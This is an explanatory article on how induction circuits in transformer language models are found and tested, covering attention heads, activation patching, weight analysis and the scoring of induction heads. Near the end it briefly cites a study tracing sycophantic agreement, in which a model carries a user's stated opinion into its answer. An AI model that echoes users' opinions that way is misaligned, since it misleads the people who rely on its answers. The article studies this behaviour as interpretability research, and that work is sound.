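# How induction circuits in transformers are identified and tested against behaviour

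## How attention heads work and what a circuit claim says

An induction circuit is a small group of components in a language model that continues a sequence from earlier in the same text. If B followed A earlier, the circuit raises the probability of B when A appears again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found such circuits in models with only two layers and named their key component the "induction head". The circuit has since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, uses it as a case study in three chapters. Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

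### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues. At every position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit for each entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

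Loss measures how bad the model's prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and an even spread over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so experimenters often report a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because a component's effect on probability depends heavily on the starting probability. For example, a component that adds 2 to one token's logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

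### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 this is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. A standard layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and at the end of the model it comes to:

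final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

One matrix multiplication takes this final vector to the logits, and multiplication distributes over a sum. A researcher can therefore work out how much each head adds directly to each logit, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. (Real models also rescale the vector before each component reads it. Analyses usually treat that scale as a constant for a given input.)

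A head also has indirect effects. What it writes stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers call this composition, and it makes circuits possible.

### Inside an attention head

At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. To score how strongly position 4 draws on position 2, the head takes the dot product of the query at 4 with the key at 2 and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores for positions 1 to 4 into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values at those positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 4.

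The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Here is an invented one, for the four-token text "zib lor fen zib":

| Current token | zib (1) | lor (2) | fen (3) | zib (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zib (1) | 1.00 | | | |
| lor (2) | 0.92 | 0.08 | | |
| fen (3) | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 | |
| zib (4) | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Each row shows where the head takes its information from at one current position. The blank cells correspond to later tokens, which the model cannot use. In the bottom row, at the second "zib", 87% of the weight falls on "lor", the token that followed the first "zib". The tokens in the middle rows have no earlier occurrence to match, but each row's weights must still add up to 1, and here most of the weight falls on the first token. A recognisable shape that recurs across heads and models is called an attention motif. In one such motif, the heavy weights lie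 just left of the diagonal, which means the head attends to the previous token throughout.

Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so even a large weight, such as 0.87, adds very little to the head's output if the value vector is tiny.

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head performs two separable computations. The query and key matrices act only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. For a given attention weight, the source token has the same effect on the logits whatever the current token is. This separation causes errors. In a one-layer model, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep …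 in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends on "keep", not on "in" or "at".

### The repeated-sequence task

The standard test of induction is short. Give the model a text containing "zib lor", carry on with other tokens, then write "zib" again. The next token should be "lor". (A real tokenizer would probably split these invented words, so think of each one as a single token. In practice researchers draw tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeat the whole sequence.)

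Ordinary text would make a poor test for induction heads. A model that has read "Barack Obama" and sees "Barack" again will very likely predict "Obama", but it would have done so without the earlier mention because the pair is common in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) raises a subtler concern. Some heads look much like induction heads on ordinary text but copy any earlier token that could plausibly come next, whether or not it followed the current token before.

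Random tokens remove both problems, because nothing memorised in training links "zib" to "lor", and "lor" is no more plausible after "zib" than any other token. On the first pass through the sequence, a model can do no better than assign every token equal probability, which gives a loss of about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Any large fall in loss on the second pass must come from the text itself.

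### Three claims about a circuit

Suppose a model passes this test and one of its heads shows the pattern in the table. Saying that the model "has an induction circuit" could then mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

Calling a head an induction head may mean only that, when a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Anyone can check this by running the model and reading its attention patterns, without intervening on the model. Later researchers turned this check into a numerical score.

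A claim about wiring goes further, because it must explain the bottom row of the table. The second "zib" matches the key at "lor", so that key must carry the information that "zib" came just before, which the embedding of "lor" doesn't contain. In the two-layer models, an earlier head supplies it by copying information about each token one position forward. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit claim must therefore get the edges right as well as the nodes, and two models could produce the same attention pattern through different edges. The evidence comes from the weight matrices or from experiments that disturb one connection at a time.

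A further claim is that the model's behaviour depends on these components, so it would stop predicting "lor" without them. Even a perfect attention pattern with known wiring doesn't establish this. The OV circuit might write something that barely changes the logit for "lor", or another head might do the same job, in which case removing the first head could leave the prediction unchanged.

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. They treated its match with the two-head wiring and its role in wider behaviour as separate claims that still needed evidence. They also graded their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the fall in loss later in a text. They rated this evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but medium and correlational for large models.

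### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether behaviour depends on a component by interfering with the component and measuring what changes. An ablation overwrites the component's output, and zero ablation, the simplest kind, replaces it with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of Google's BERT model and found that most contributed little.

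However, setting a head's output to zero can put later layers in a state that never arises in normal use, because they developed in training alongside the head's usual output. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over some set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output as a constant average plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A big drop under zero ablation may therefore come from losing a constant that later layers rely on, rather than from anything to do with "zib" and "lor".

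Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different input. The replacement is a realistic value, but it carries information from the wrong input.

In activation patching, researchers choose that other input deliberately. They might pair a clean prompt, "zib lor fen zib", with a corrupted one, "zib mup fen zib". They save a head's output from a run on one prompt, paste it into a run on the other, and measure how far the answer moves. Suppose the logit of "lor" minus the logit of "mup" is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If pasting one head's clean output into the corrupted run brings the difference to +1, the patch has recovered 5 of the 8 points, or about 63%.

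The choice of corrupted prompt limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching picks out only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Changing "lor" to "mup" tests which components carry the identity of the copied token. It reveals almost nothing about how the head found the right place, because the two "zib"s match in both prompts. Testing that requires a corrupted prompt that breaks the match, such as "dax lor fen zib".

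### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other. To test necessity, researchers paste corrupted activations into a clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks (noising, the same operation as resample ablation). To test sufficiency, they paste clean activations into a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns (denoising).

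Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to explain why corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting only one does no visible harm. Real models have something close to the second circuit: backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so a removal test would have shown only the remaining 30%.

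A sufficiency test can mislead when components work in series. An induction head's output from the clean run already contains the results of every earlier step. Pasting it into the corrupted run may restore "lor" by itself, even though the head could not have produced that output without the earlier head that supplied its keys. A stricter test keeps only the proposed circuit and overwrites everything outside it. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and that the rest depends on components outside it.

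The two tests can pick out sets of different sizes even for a single prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted single MLP units and single channels of attention heads in a model built like the smallest GPT-2. One prediction failed when thirteen of these components were removed, but eight were enough to produce it when everything else at that position was set to zero. The keep-only test probably needs fewer components because it also zeroes the many that work against the answer, while the removal test leaves them active.

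Any removal test also needs a control, because taking parts out of a network tends to do some damage whatever the parts are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a random set with the same number and types of components, and count only the extra harm:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Here, a component or circuit is causally necessary when removing it harms performance more than removing comparable parts does. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without a random set of comparable parts, and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

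Even a circuit with a clearly positive score may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models, and most proved necessary for their task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of finding the circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of what the removal tests found consisted of components that the models use for nearly everything.

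## 2021: the two-head circuit read from the weights

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how induction heads function, largely by multiplying the models' weight matrices. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the input tokens, so the computation expands into a sum, much as (1 + a)(1 + b) expands into 1 + a + b + ab. Each term is one route from an input token to the logits. With 12 heads in each layer, a two-layer model has one direct route, 24 routes through a single head and 144 routes through one head in each layer.

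The direct route moves no information between positions, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Any information from earlier in the text has to pass through an attention head.

### The circuit, step by step

Take "zib lor fen zib" again. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction of "lor".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "lor" it attends to the first "zib" and adds a vector encoding "zib" to the residual stream. The stream at "lor" now holds the embedding of "lor" plus a record that "zib" came just before. In the same way, the stream at "fen" gains a record of "lor".
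2. In the second layer, an induction head computes its query at the second "zib" from that token's own embedding. Its key matrix picks up the record of the preceding token, so the key at "lor" encodes "zib" and the key at "fen" encodes "lor". The query matches the key at "lor", and most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head's value matrix picks up the embedding of "lor" itself. Its output matrix turns this into a vector that raises the logit of "lor" at the second "zib".

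The circuit works by shifting the keys by one token, so a query for "zib" matches the token that followed an earlier "zib". Olsson and colleagues note that the identity of the attended token therefore has almost no effect on where the head attends and matters only for what it copies. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

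In the trained model, however, the first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token but also somewhat to the current token and the one two positions back.

### Three ways for heads to compose

The two heads are joined by K-composition, one of three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues distinguish. In K-composition, a later head, here the induction head, computes its keys from an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head computes its queries from that output. Both change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. For example, if one head carries information from position 1 to position 2 and another carries it on to position 4, the pair acts like a single head that attends from 4 to 1.

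The attention scores of a second-layer head also expand into a sum. Leaving position aside, the residual stream after the first layer has 13 parts: the token embedding and the outputs of 12 heads. The query and key are each computed from these 13 parts, so every score is a sum of 169 terms. The minimal induction circuit needs only the term that pairs the current token's embedding on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side.

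Elhage and colleagues found significant K-composition in their two-layer model, but no significant Q- or V-composition. Many weak V-composed pairs of heads could still have mattered in aggregate, so they froze the attention patterns and simultaneously removed all routes through two heads. This had little effect on the loss. In GPT-2, however, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an alternative induction circuit built on Q-composition.

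### Does the head copy?

If this account is right, an induction head's weights should contain an OV circuit that raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. They should also contain a QK circuit that matches the current token with an identical token one place before the attended position.

Multiplying the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices together gives a table of how much attending to each token changes the logit of every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue of this table means that some weighted mix of tokens raises the logits of that same mix. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative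 eigenvalues, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying. Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute because the values have only 64 entries, so a 64-by-64 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full table.

Three invented heads with a vocabulary of two tokens show how the test works and how it can fail:

| Head | Attending to "zib" changes the logits of "zib" and "lor" by | Attending to "lor" changes the logits of "zib" and "lor" by | Eigenvalues |
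|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +3 and +1 | +1 and +2 | 3.6 and 1.4 |
| Swaps | 0 and +1 | +1 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Deceptive case | −1 and +2 | −3 and +4 | 2 and 1 |

In the bottom row both eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to "zib" lowers the logit of "zib" and raises that of "lor". Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and described positive eigenvalues as a sign of "copying on average". They used the statistic because it agreed with their inspection of the matrices and with other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's.

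Copying alone doesn't make a head an induction head. In a one-layer model, which had no induction heads, 10 of the 12 heads passed the eigenvalue test for copying.

### Does the head match the right position?

The induction term in the QK circuit is also a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It comes from this product:

(embedding)ᵀ × (induction head's QK matrix) × (previous-token head's OV matrix) × embedding

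The entry in row "zib" and column "zib" is the amount added to the attention score when the current token and the token before the attended position are both "zib". If the circuit matches identical tokens, the large entries should lie on the diagonal, and the eigenvalues should again be mostly positive. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were on each table, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both measures are high.

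They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads by their strong K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. But strong composition can have any sign, so a head could use the previous-token record to avoid matching tokens. Their selection method also did not require the OV eigenvalues to be positive. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a more literal check, testing whether the token that most excites the second-layer head through this path is the identical token.

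### How strongly are two heads connected?

To find connected heads in the first place, Elhage and colleagues used a composition score. Let W be the matrix through which an earlier head writes (its OV matrix), and R the matrix through which a later head reads (its QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, or its OV matrix for V-composition). Then:

composition score = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

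Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions in which the earlier head writes. In two dimensions, suppose the earlier head writes only along the first axis:

W = [1 0; 0 0], so ‖W‖ = 1

(The semicolon separates the rows.) Four possible later heads give these scores:

| R | What the later head reads | ‖RW‖ | ‖R‖ | Score |
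|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1 0; 0 0] | First axis only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [0 0; 0 1] | Second axis only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| [1 0; 0 1] | Both axes equally | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| [1 0; 0 3] | Both, but the second three times as strongly | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

The last two heads receive the same signal from the earlier head, yet their scores differ by more than a factor of two because the score measures that signal relative to everything else the later head could read. Even unrelated matrices overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

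*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* originally included a diagram in which a single first-layer head fed the induction heads. The diagram contained an error because a software bug multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, which made the calculation respond strongly to induction wiring and filter out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head still feeds the induction heads, but two of them also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. These two induction heads can probably match on more than one preceding token, so the minimal circuit is a simplification even of the model that inspired it.

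Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) describe two deeper problems with the score in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. It gives extra weight to the few directions in which the matrices are strongest, and it changes when researchers rescale or simplify the weights, as they routinely do before an analysis. They proposed a measure of how much the directions one head writes overlap with those another head reads, regardless of strength. They compared the two measures on a two-layer attention-only model with two clear previous-token heads. The new measure was high for the links between both of these heads and the top induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of the two links and relatively high for many other pairs. A low composition score is therefore weak evidence that two heads are unconnected.

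### What the weights establish

These tests need no input text. The OV and QK tables cover every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, whereas running the model shows only what a head did on the chosen examples. If an induction head's tables have strong diagonals, then even in untried texts, attending to "lor" will raise the logit of "lor", and a position preceded by "zib" will get a higher attention score when the current token is "zib".

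But a term can have the right form and still be too small to matter. The induction term is added to 168 others, and softmax then compares the total at each position with the totals everywhere else, so the weights don't directly show where a head will attend. Elhage and colleagues therefore also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended where the theory predicted. They regarded this as probably the hardest test available.

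### Why one layer is not enough

In a standard one-layer model, a head computes the key at "lor" from the embedding of "lor" and its position. No earlier head has added a record of the preceding token, so the key can't depend on it. Compare these two texts:

- zib lor fen dax zib
- fen lor zib dax zib

Induction should predict "lor" after the top text and "dax" after the bottom one. In both texts, "lor" is the second token, "dax" is the fourth, and the current token is "zib" at the same position. A first-layer head must therefore give each candidate the same score in both texts, so it can't favour "lor" in one and "dax" in the other.

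Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the previous position, in a proportion learned during training. With this change, even one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked. The ordinary one-layer model is therefore missing a key that depends on the preceding token, which a second layer usually provides.

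Ordinary training gives the same result. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers on web text, running each depth three times. They measured how much repeating a random sequence raised the log probability of the right token. In one-layer models the gain stayed near zero throughout training, while deeper models acquired induction abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps. By the end of training, repetition typically made the right token about 30 times as probable in the two-layer models that predict from left to right.

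*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more general limit, which covers one-layer models with any MLP after the attention heads. The proof treats induction as a communication problem. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob has to report one of them, but only Bob knows which. They form a text by putting one of Bob's tokens before each of Alice's bits. Bob uses a question mark for the bit he needs and a 0 for each of the others. The text ends with another question mark, so a model that performs induction will output the bit Bob needs.

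In a one-layer model, each head's output at the end is a weighted average over the text. Alice can calculate her tokens' share of that average without knowing where Bob put his question mark, and send it to him as a short list of numbers. Bob adds his own share and reads off the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message has to contain enough information for all of them. The model must therefore satisfy:

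heads × embedding dimension × bits of precision ≥ constant × length of text

The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's tokens into Alice's positions before the second layer computes its attention. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and its precision need only grow with the logarithm of the text's length. One head per layer is enough, as a theorem in *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also shows.

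The theorem rules out induction only in one-layer models that are too small for the length of the text. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision multiply to about 147,000, far above the 2,048 tokens that the models of Elhage and colleagues could process at once. A wide one-layer model could in principle bring the whole text to the last position and search it with its MLP. A better explanation for why trained one-layer models fail at ordinary lengths is that their keys carry no information about the previous token.

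### Why MLPs get in the way

The expansion into separate routes fails when a model has MLPs, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function, and the result for a sum is generally not the sum of the results. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero changes 2 and −3 into 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Applied to the sum of 2 and −3, which is −1, it gives 0. Once the output of a previous-token head has gone through an MLP together with everything else in the residual stream, no fixed matrix describes that head's effect on a later key.

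In a model with MLPs, the two heads are still directly connected, and researchers can still calculate the composition score of that connection. But information may also pass between the heads through an MLP, and a layer in between may have altered the token embedding that the induction head uses for its query. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

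Normalisation causes a smaller problem, even without MLPs, because it rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input. Catruna and Radoi trained diffusion models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Before analysing the weights, they replaced the input-dependent scale with a constant and briefly retrained the models. The gain from repetition in the two-layer models fell from 4.13 to 3.67 natural-log units, so the circuit they read from the weights comes from a slightly different model than the one they first trained.

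### A controlled check: Gaussian match-and-copy

Where the weights are hard to read, researchers can still check whether the two heads appear in the right order and at the right time. For this purpose, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, built a task that uses random vectors instead of words. In a typical version, the model receives eight vectors of 16 numbers each, drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A ninth vector, the query, has a correlation of about 0.7 with one of the eight, chosen at random, and none with the others. The model must output a fixed linear transformation of the vector right after the match. Every example has new vectors, so the model can't rely on memorised ones, and it can identify the match only by comparing the vectors with the query.

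Gonon and colleagues trained a small two-layer version of Meta's language model Llama 3, with nine heads in each layer. The loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and then levelled off. At step 120, before the drop, no head showed either attention pattern clearly. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended strongly to the previous position, and heads in the second attended from the query to the vector after the match. The highest scores for both patterns rose almost to 1 as the loss fell. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2's architecture, using 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. In harder versions, the change came later and more gradually, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head.

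Single-layer models never solved the task. Some of their heads began to develop one pattern or the other, but the loss didn't make the characteristic drop. The contexts were as short as 8 or 16 vectors, so the models were probably large enough. This again suggests that they failed because they had no connection between layers.

These models contain MLPs, so the evidence for the circuit comes from attention patterns, layer order and timing rather than the weight tests of 2021. Gonon and colleagues designed the task to make this circuit emerge reliably and to rule out the shortcuts that other data allow, so its regular appearance here is weak evidence of how often models trained on ordinary text rely on it.

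The learned mechanism carried over to other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the internal layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with arbitrary labels, then repeated one of them, and the model had to give that character's label. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that training from scratch required.

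## 2022: defining an induction head by what it attends to

The weight tests of 2021 worked on small models without MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues never settled exactly what made a head an induction head. Olsson and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later described the first induction heads as a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In 2022 they needed a more exact definition, because they wanted to follow induction heads through the training of 34 models. They could not read a circuit out of the weights each time, since some of these models had 40 layers, many had MLPs, and they measured the small ones at 200 points in training.

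"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two things it does when a sequence of random tokens repeats. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Prefix matching depends on the head's QK circuit and copying on its OV circuit. The definition doesn't mention a previous-token head or how heads are connected.

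The published wording of prefix matching reverses the intended token order. It originally described attention to tokens "preceded by the current token", which was right, but a correction in September 2022 changed this to tokens that came before the earlier occurrence of the current token. The next sentence of the definition gives the intended meaning, that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. Later studies measure attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

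### How the two scores work

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. They wrote the sequence four times in a row and put a start token in front. For each token in the repeats, they took the head's attention to the tokens that had followed the same token in earlier copies. The prefix-matching score is the average of these weights across ten such texts. The start token gives a head somewhere to attend when nothing matches. Without it, some heads that do prefix matching on real text would get misleadingly low scores.

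Using four copies leaves open how to average the attention. A token in the fourth copy has three correct targets, which share a total attention of 1. Averaging over individual cells would therefore limit even a perfect head to about 0.5, whereas first adding up the attention to the targets in each row would let it reach 1. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also used four copies and found scores as high as 0.98, so they can't have averaged over individual cells.

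Many later studies use only two copies, which removes the ambiguity. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for a sequence of N tokens written twice:

score = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] ÷ (N − 1)

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, and a start token, if there is one, has position 0.

For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens without repeating them. They converted the head's output directly into changes in the logits, subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero. They then calculated the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sequence. The final score ranges from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended one. If a head attending to "lor" raises "lor" by 2 and "zib" by 0.5, and lowers "fen", four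 fifths of the increase goes to "lor", so the copying score is positive.

Nothing repeats in this sequence, so an induction head has no match to find. The copying score therefore measures what the head writes about whichever tokens it attends to, not whether it copies the right token during induction.

In small attention-only models, the copying score correlated well with the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues in the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score with the eigenvalues of the part of the QK circuit that reads from previous-token heads. This is good evidence that the scores and the weight-based tests pick out the same heads, but only in models whose weights researchers could already interpret.

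### A worked example

Take the three-token sequence "zib lor fen", written twice after a start token. Here is an invented attention pattern for one head:

| Current token | start (0) | zib (1) | lor (2) | fen (3) | zib (4) | lor (5) | fen (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start (0) | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| zib (1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | | | | | |
| lor (2) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | | | | |
| fen (3) | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | | | |
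| zib (4) | 0.10 | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.03 | | |
| lor (5) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.70** | 0.04 | 0.03 | |
| fen (6) | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the first copy nothing has repeated yet, and the head attends mostly to the start token. In the second copy, "zib" attends to the first "lor" and "lor" attends to the first "fen". With N = 3, the formula counts the two cells in bold, so the score is (0.80 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The last "fen" also fits the induction pattern, because it attends to the second "zib", which followed the first "fen". The formula leaves this cell out because its target lies in the second copy. Including it would lower the score to 0.70.

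The counted cells lie on a diagonal, and other kinds of head would light up other diagonals. The averages below come from the second copy and leave out the start token:

| Pattern | Where the second "lor" attends | Positions back | Average here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Second "zib" | 1 | 0.04 |
| Induction | First "fen" | N − 1 | 0.75 |
| Duplicate token | First "lor" | N | 0.03 |
| Token before the earlier occurrence | First "zib" | N + 1 | 0.02 |

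The bottom row is what the wording of the 2022 methods literally describes. By that measure, this head would score almost nothing.

Gonon and colleagues found the same diagonals in their match-and-copy models. Position alone doesn't show why a head attends there. A head that always attended two positions back, whatever the tokens, would score perfectly on this example.

In longer sequences the previous-token diagonal moves far from the induction diagonal, but the duplicate-token diagonal is always next to it. The induction and duplicate-token diagonals are easy to confuse, and some studies use the same name for both. In one analysis in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) classify heads as "induction" by a duplicate-token criterion, and they report the standard position separately.

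The difference matters because a duplicate-token head attends to the earlier "lor" but not to the token after it. *HeadMem* (2026) scored the heads that three families of language models use to find answers in a text. As a group, these heads attended to the token after a match in Llama and Mistral, but to the matching token itself in Qwen2.5.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses separate probes for the two patterns. The duplicate-token probe shuffles the second copy of the tokens, which keeps every repeated token but destroys the order that induction depends on.

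### Where to draw the line

Olsson and colleagues found that heads' scores fell on a continuum, with a clear subset far above chance. Anyone who wants to count or remove induction heads therefore has to choose a cut-off.

A common threshold is 0.3. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads, with sequences of 128 random tokens written twice. A model with random weights scored about 0.006 on this test, so 0.3 is far above chance, though a head with that score still sends 70% of its attention elsewhere. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, scored at least 0.3.

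The same score can mean different things in different studies, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token more attention when the text is short. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used sequences of 8 to 20 tokens and treated a score of about 0.1 as noise. In Fittschen and colleagues' test, 0.1 would be more than ten times the chance level.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tried to correct for text length by dividing a head's attention to the target by what the target would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. A head needed a ratio of at least 50 to count as part of the induction circuit. Xu set this threshold on Pythia 410M, where removing all the heads above the threshold reduced accuracy on an induction task to zero. By Xu's formula, a ratio of 50 in a 256-token text corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.2. However,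 Xu also reports previous-token ratios in the millions, which the formula cannot produce, so this conversion may not be reliable.

The number of induction heads in a model depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia 1B, about a quarter of all heads scored above a noise level that Xu estimated from random targets. Eleven heads had a ratio of at least 10, six of at least 30 and three of at least 50. Removing the top three produced 94% of the full effect on the induction task, which suggests that the strict cut-off misses little. But the intact model answered correctly only 4% of the time, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy by much.

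Other researchers select the highest-scoring heads instead of using a fixed cutoff. Yamagiwa and colleagues started from the top ten on each score. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), a study of systems that feed speech into a language model, varies the number of heads selected. Ranking makes it easy to compare equal numbers of heads, but selecting the top ten labels ten heads as induction heads even in a model that has none.

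Sorting heads by their strongest attention pattern can miss induction heads. In the larger models that Xu tested, at least 70% of heads attended most selectively to the first token. An induction head that also attends to the first token can be classed with those heads, so Xu searched for induction heads among all heads, regardless of their strongest pattern.

### Attention alone or the whole head?

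Although the 2022 definition requires both prefix matching and copying, many researchers measure only prefix matching. Crosbie and Shutova argued that this is enough, because high prefix-matching scores specifically indicate induction heads, while many less relevant heads also copy. The one-layer models of 2021 fit this argument, since most of their heads copied and none was an induction head. But measuring only prefix matching is reliable only if few heads match prefixes without copying. Olsson and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In their models, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially at the top of the range.

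*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both criteria to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check whether the heads it found to carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer were ordinary induction heads repeating the user's words. It counts a head as an induction head only if it is in the top 5% on both scores. About 51 of the 1,024 heads are in the top 5% on each score, but only seven are on both, and none of the ten main opinion heads is among those seven.

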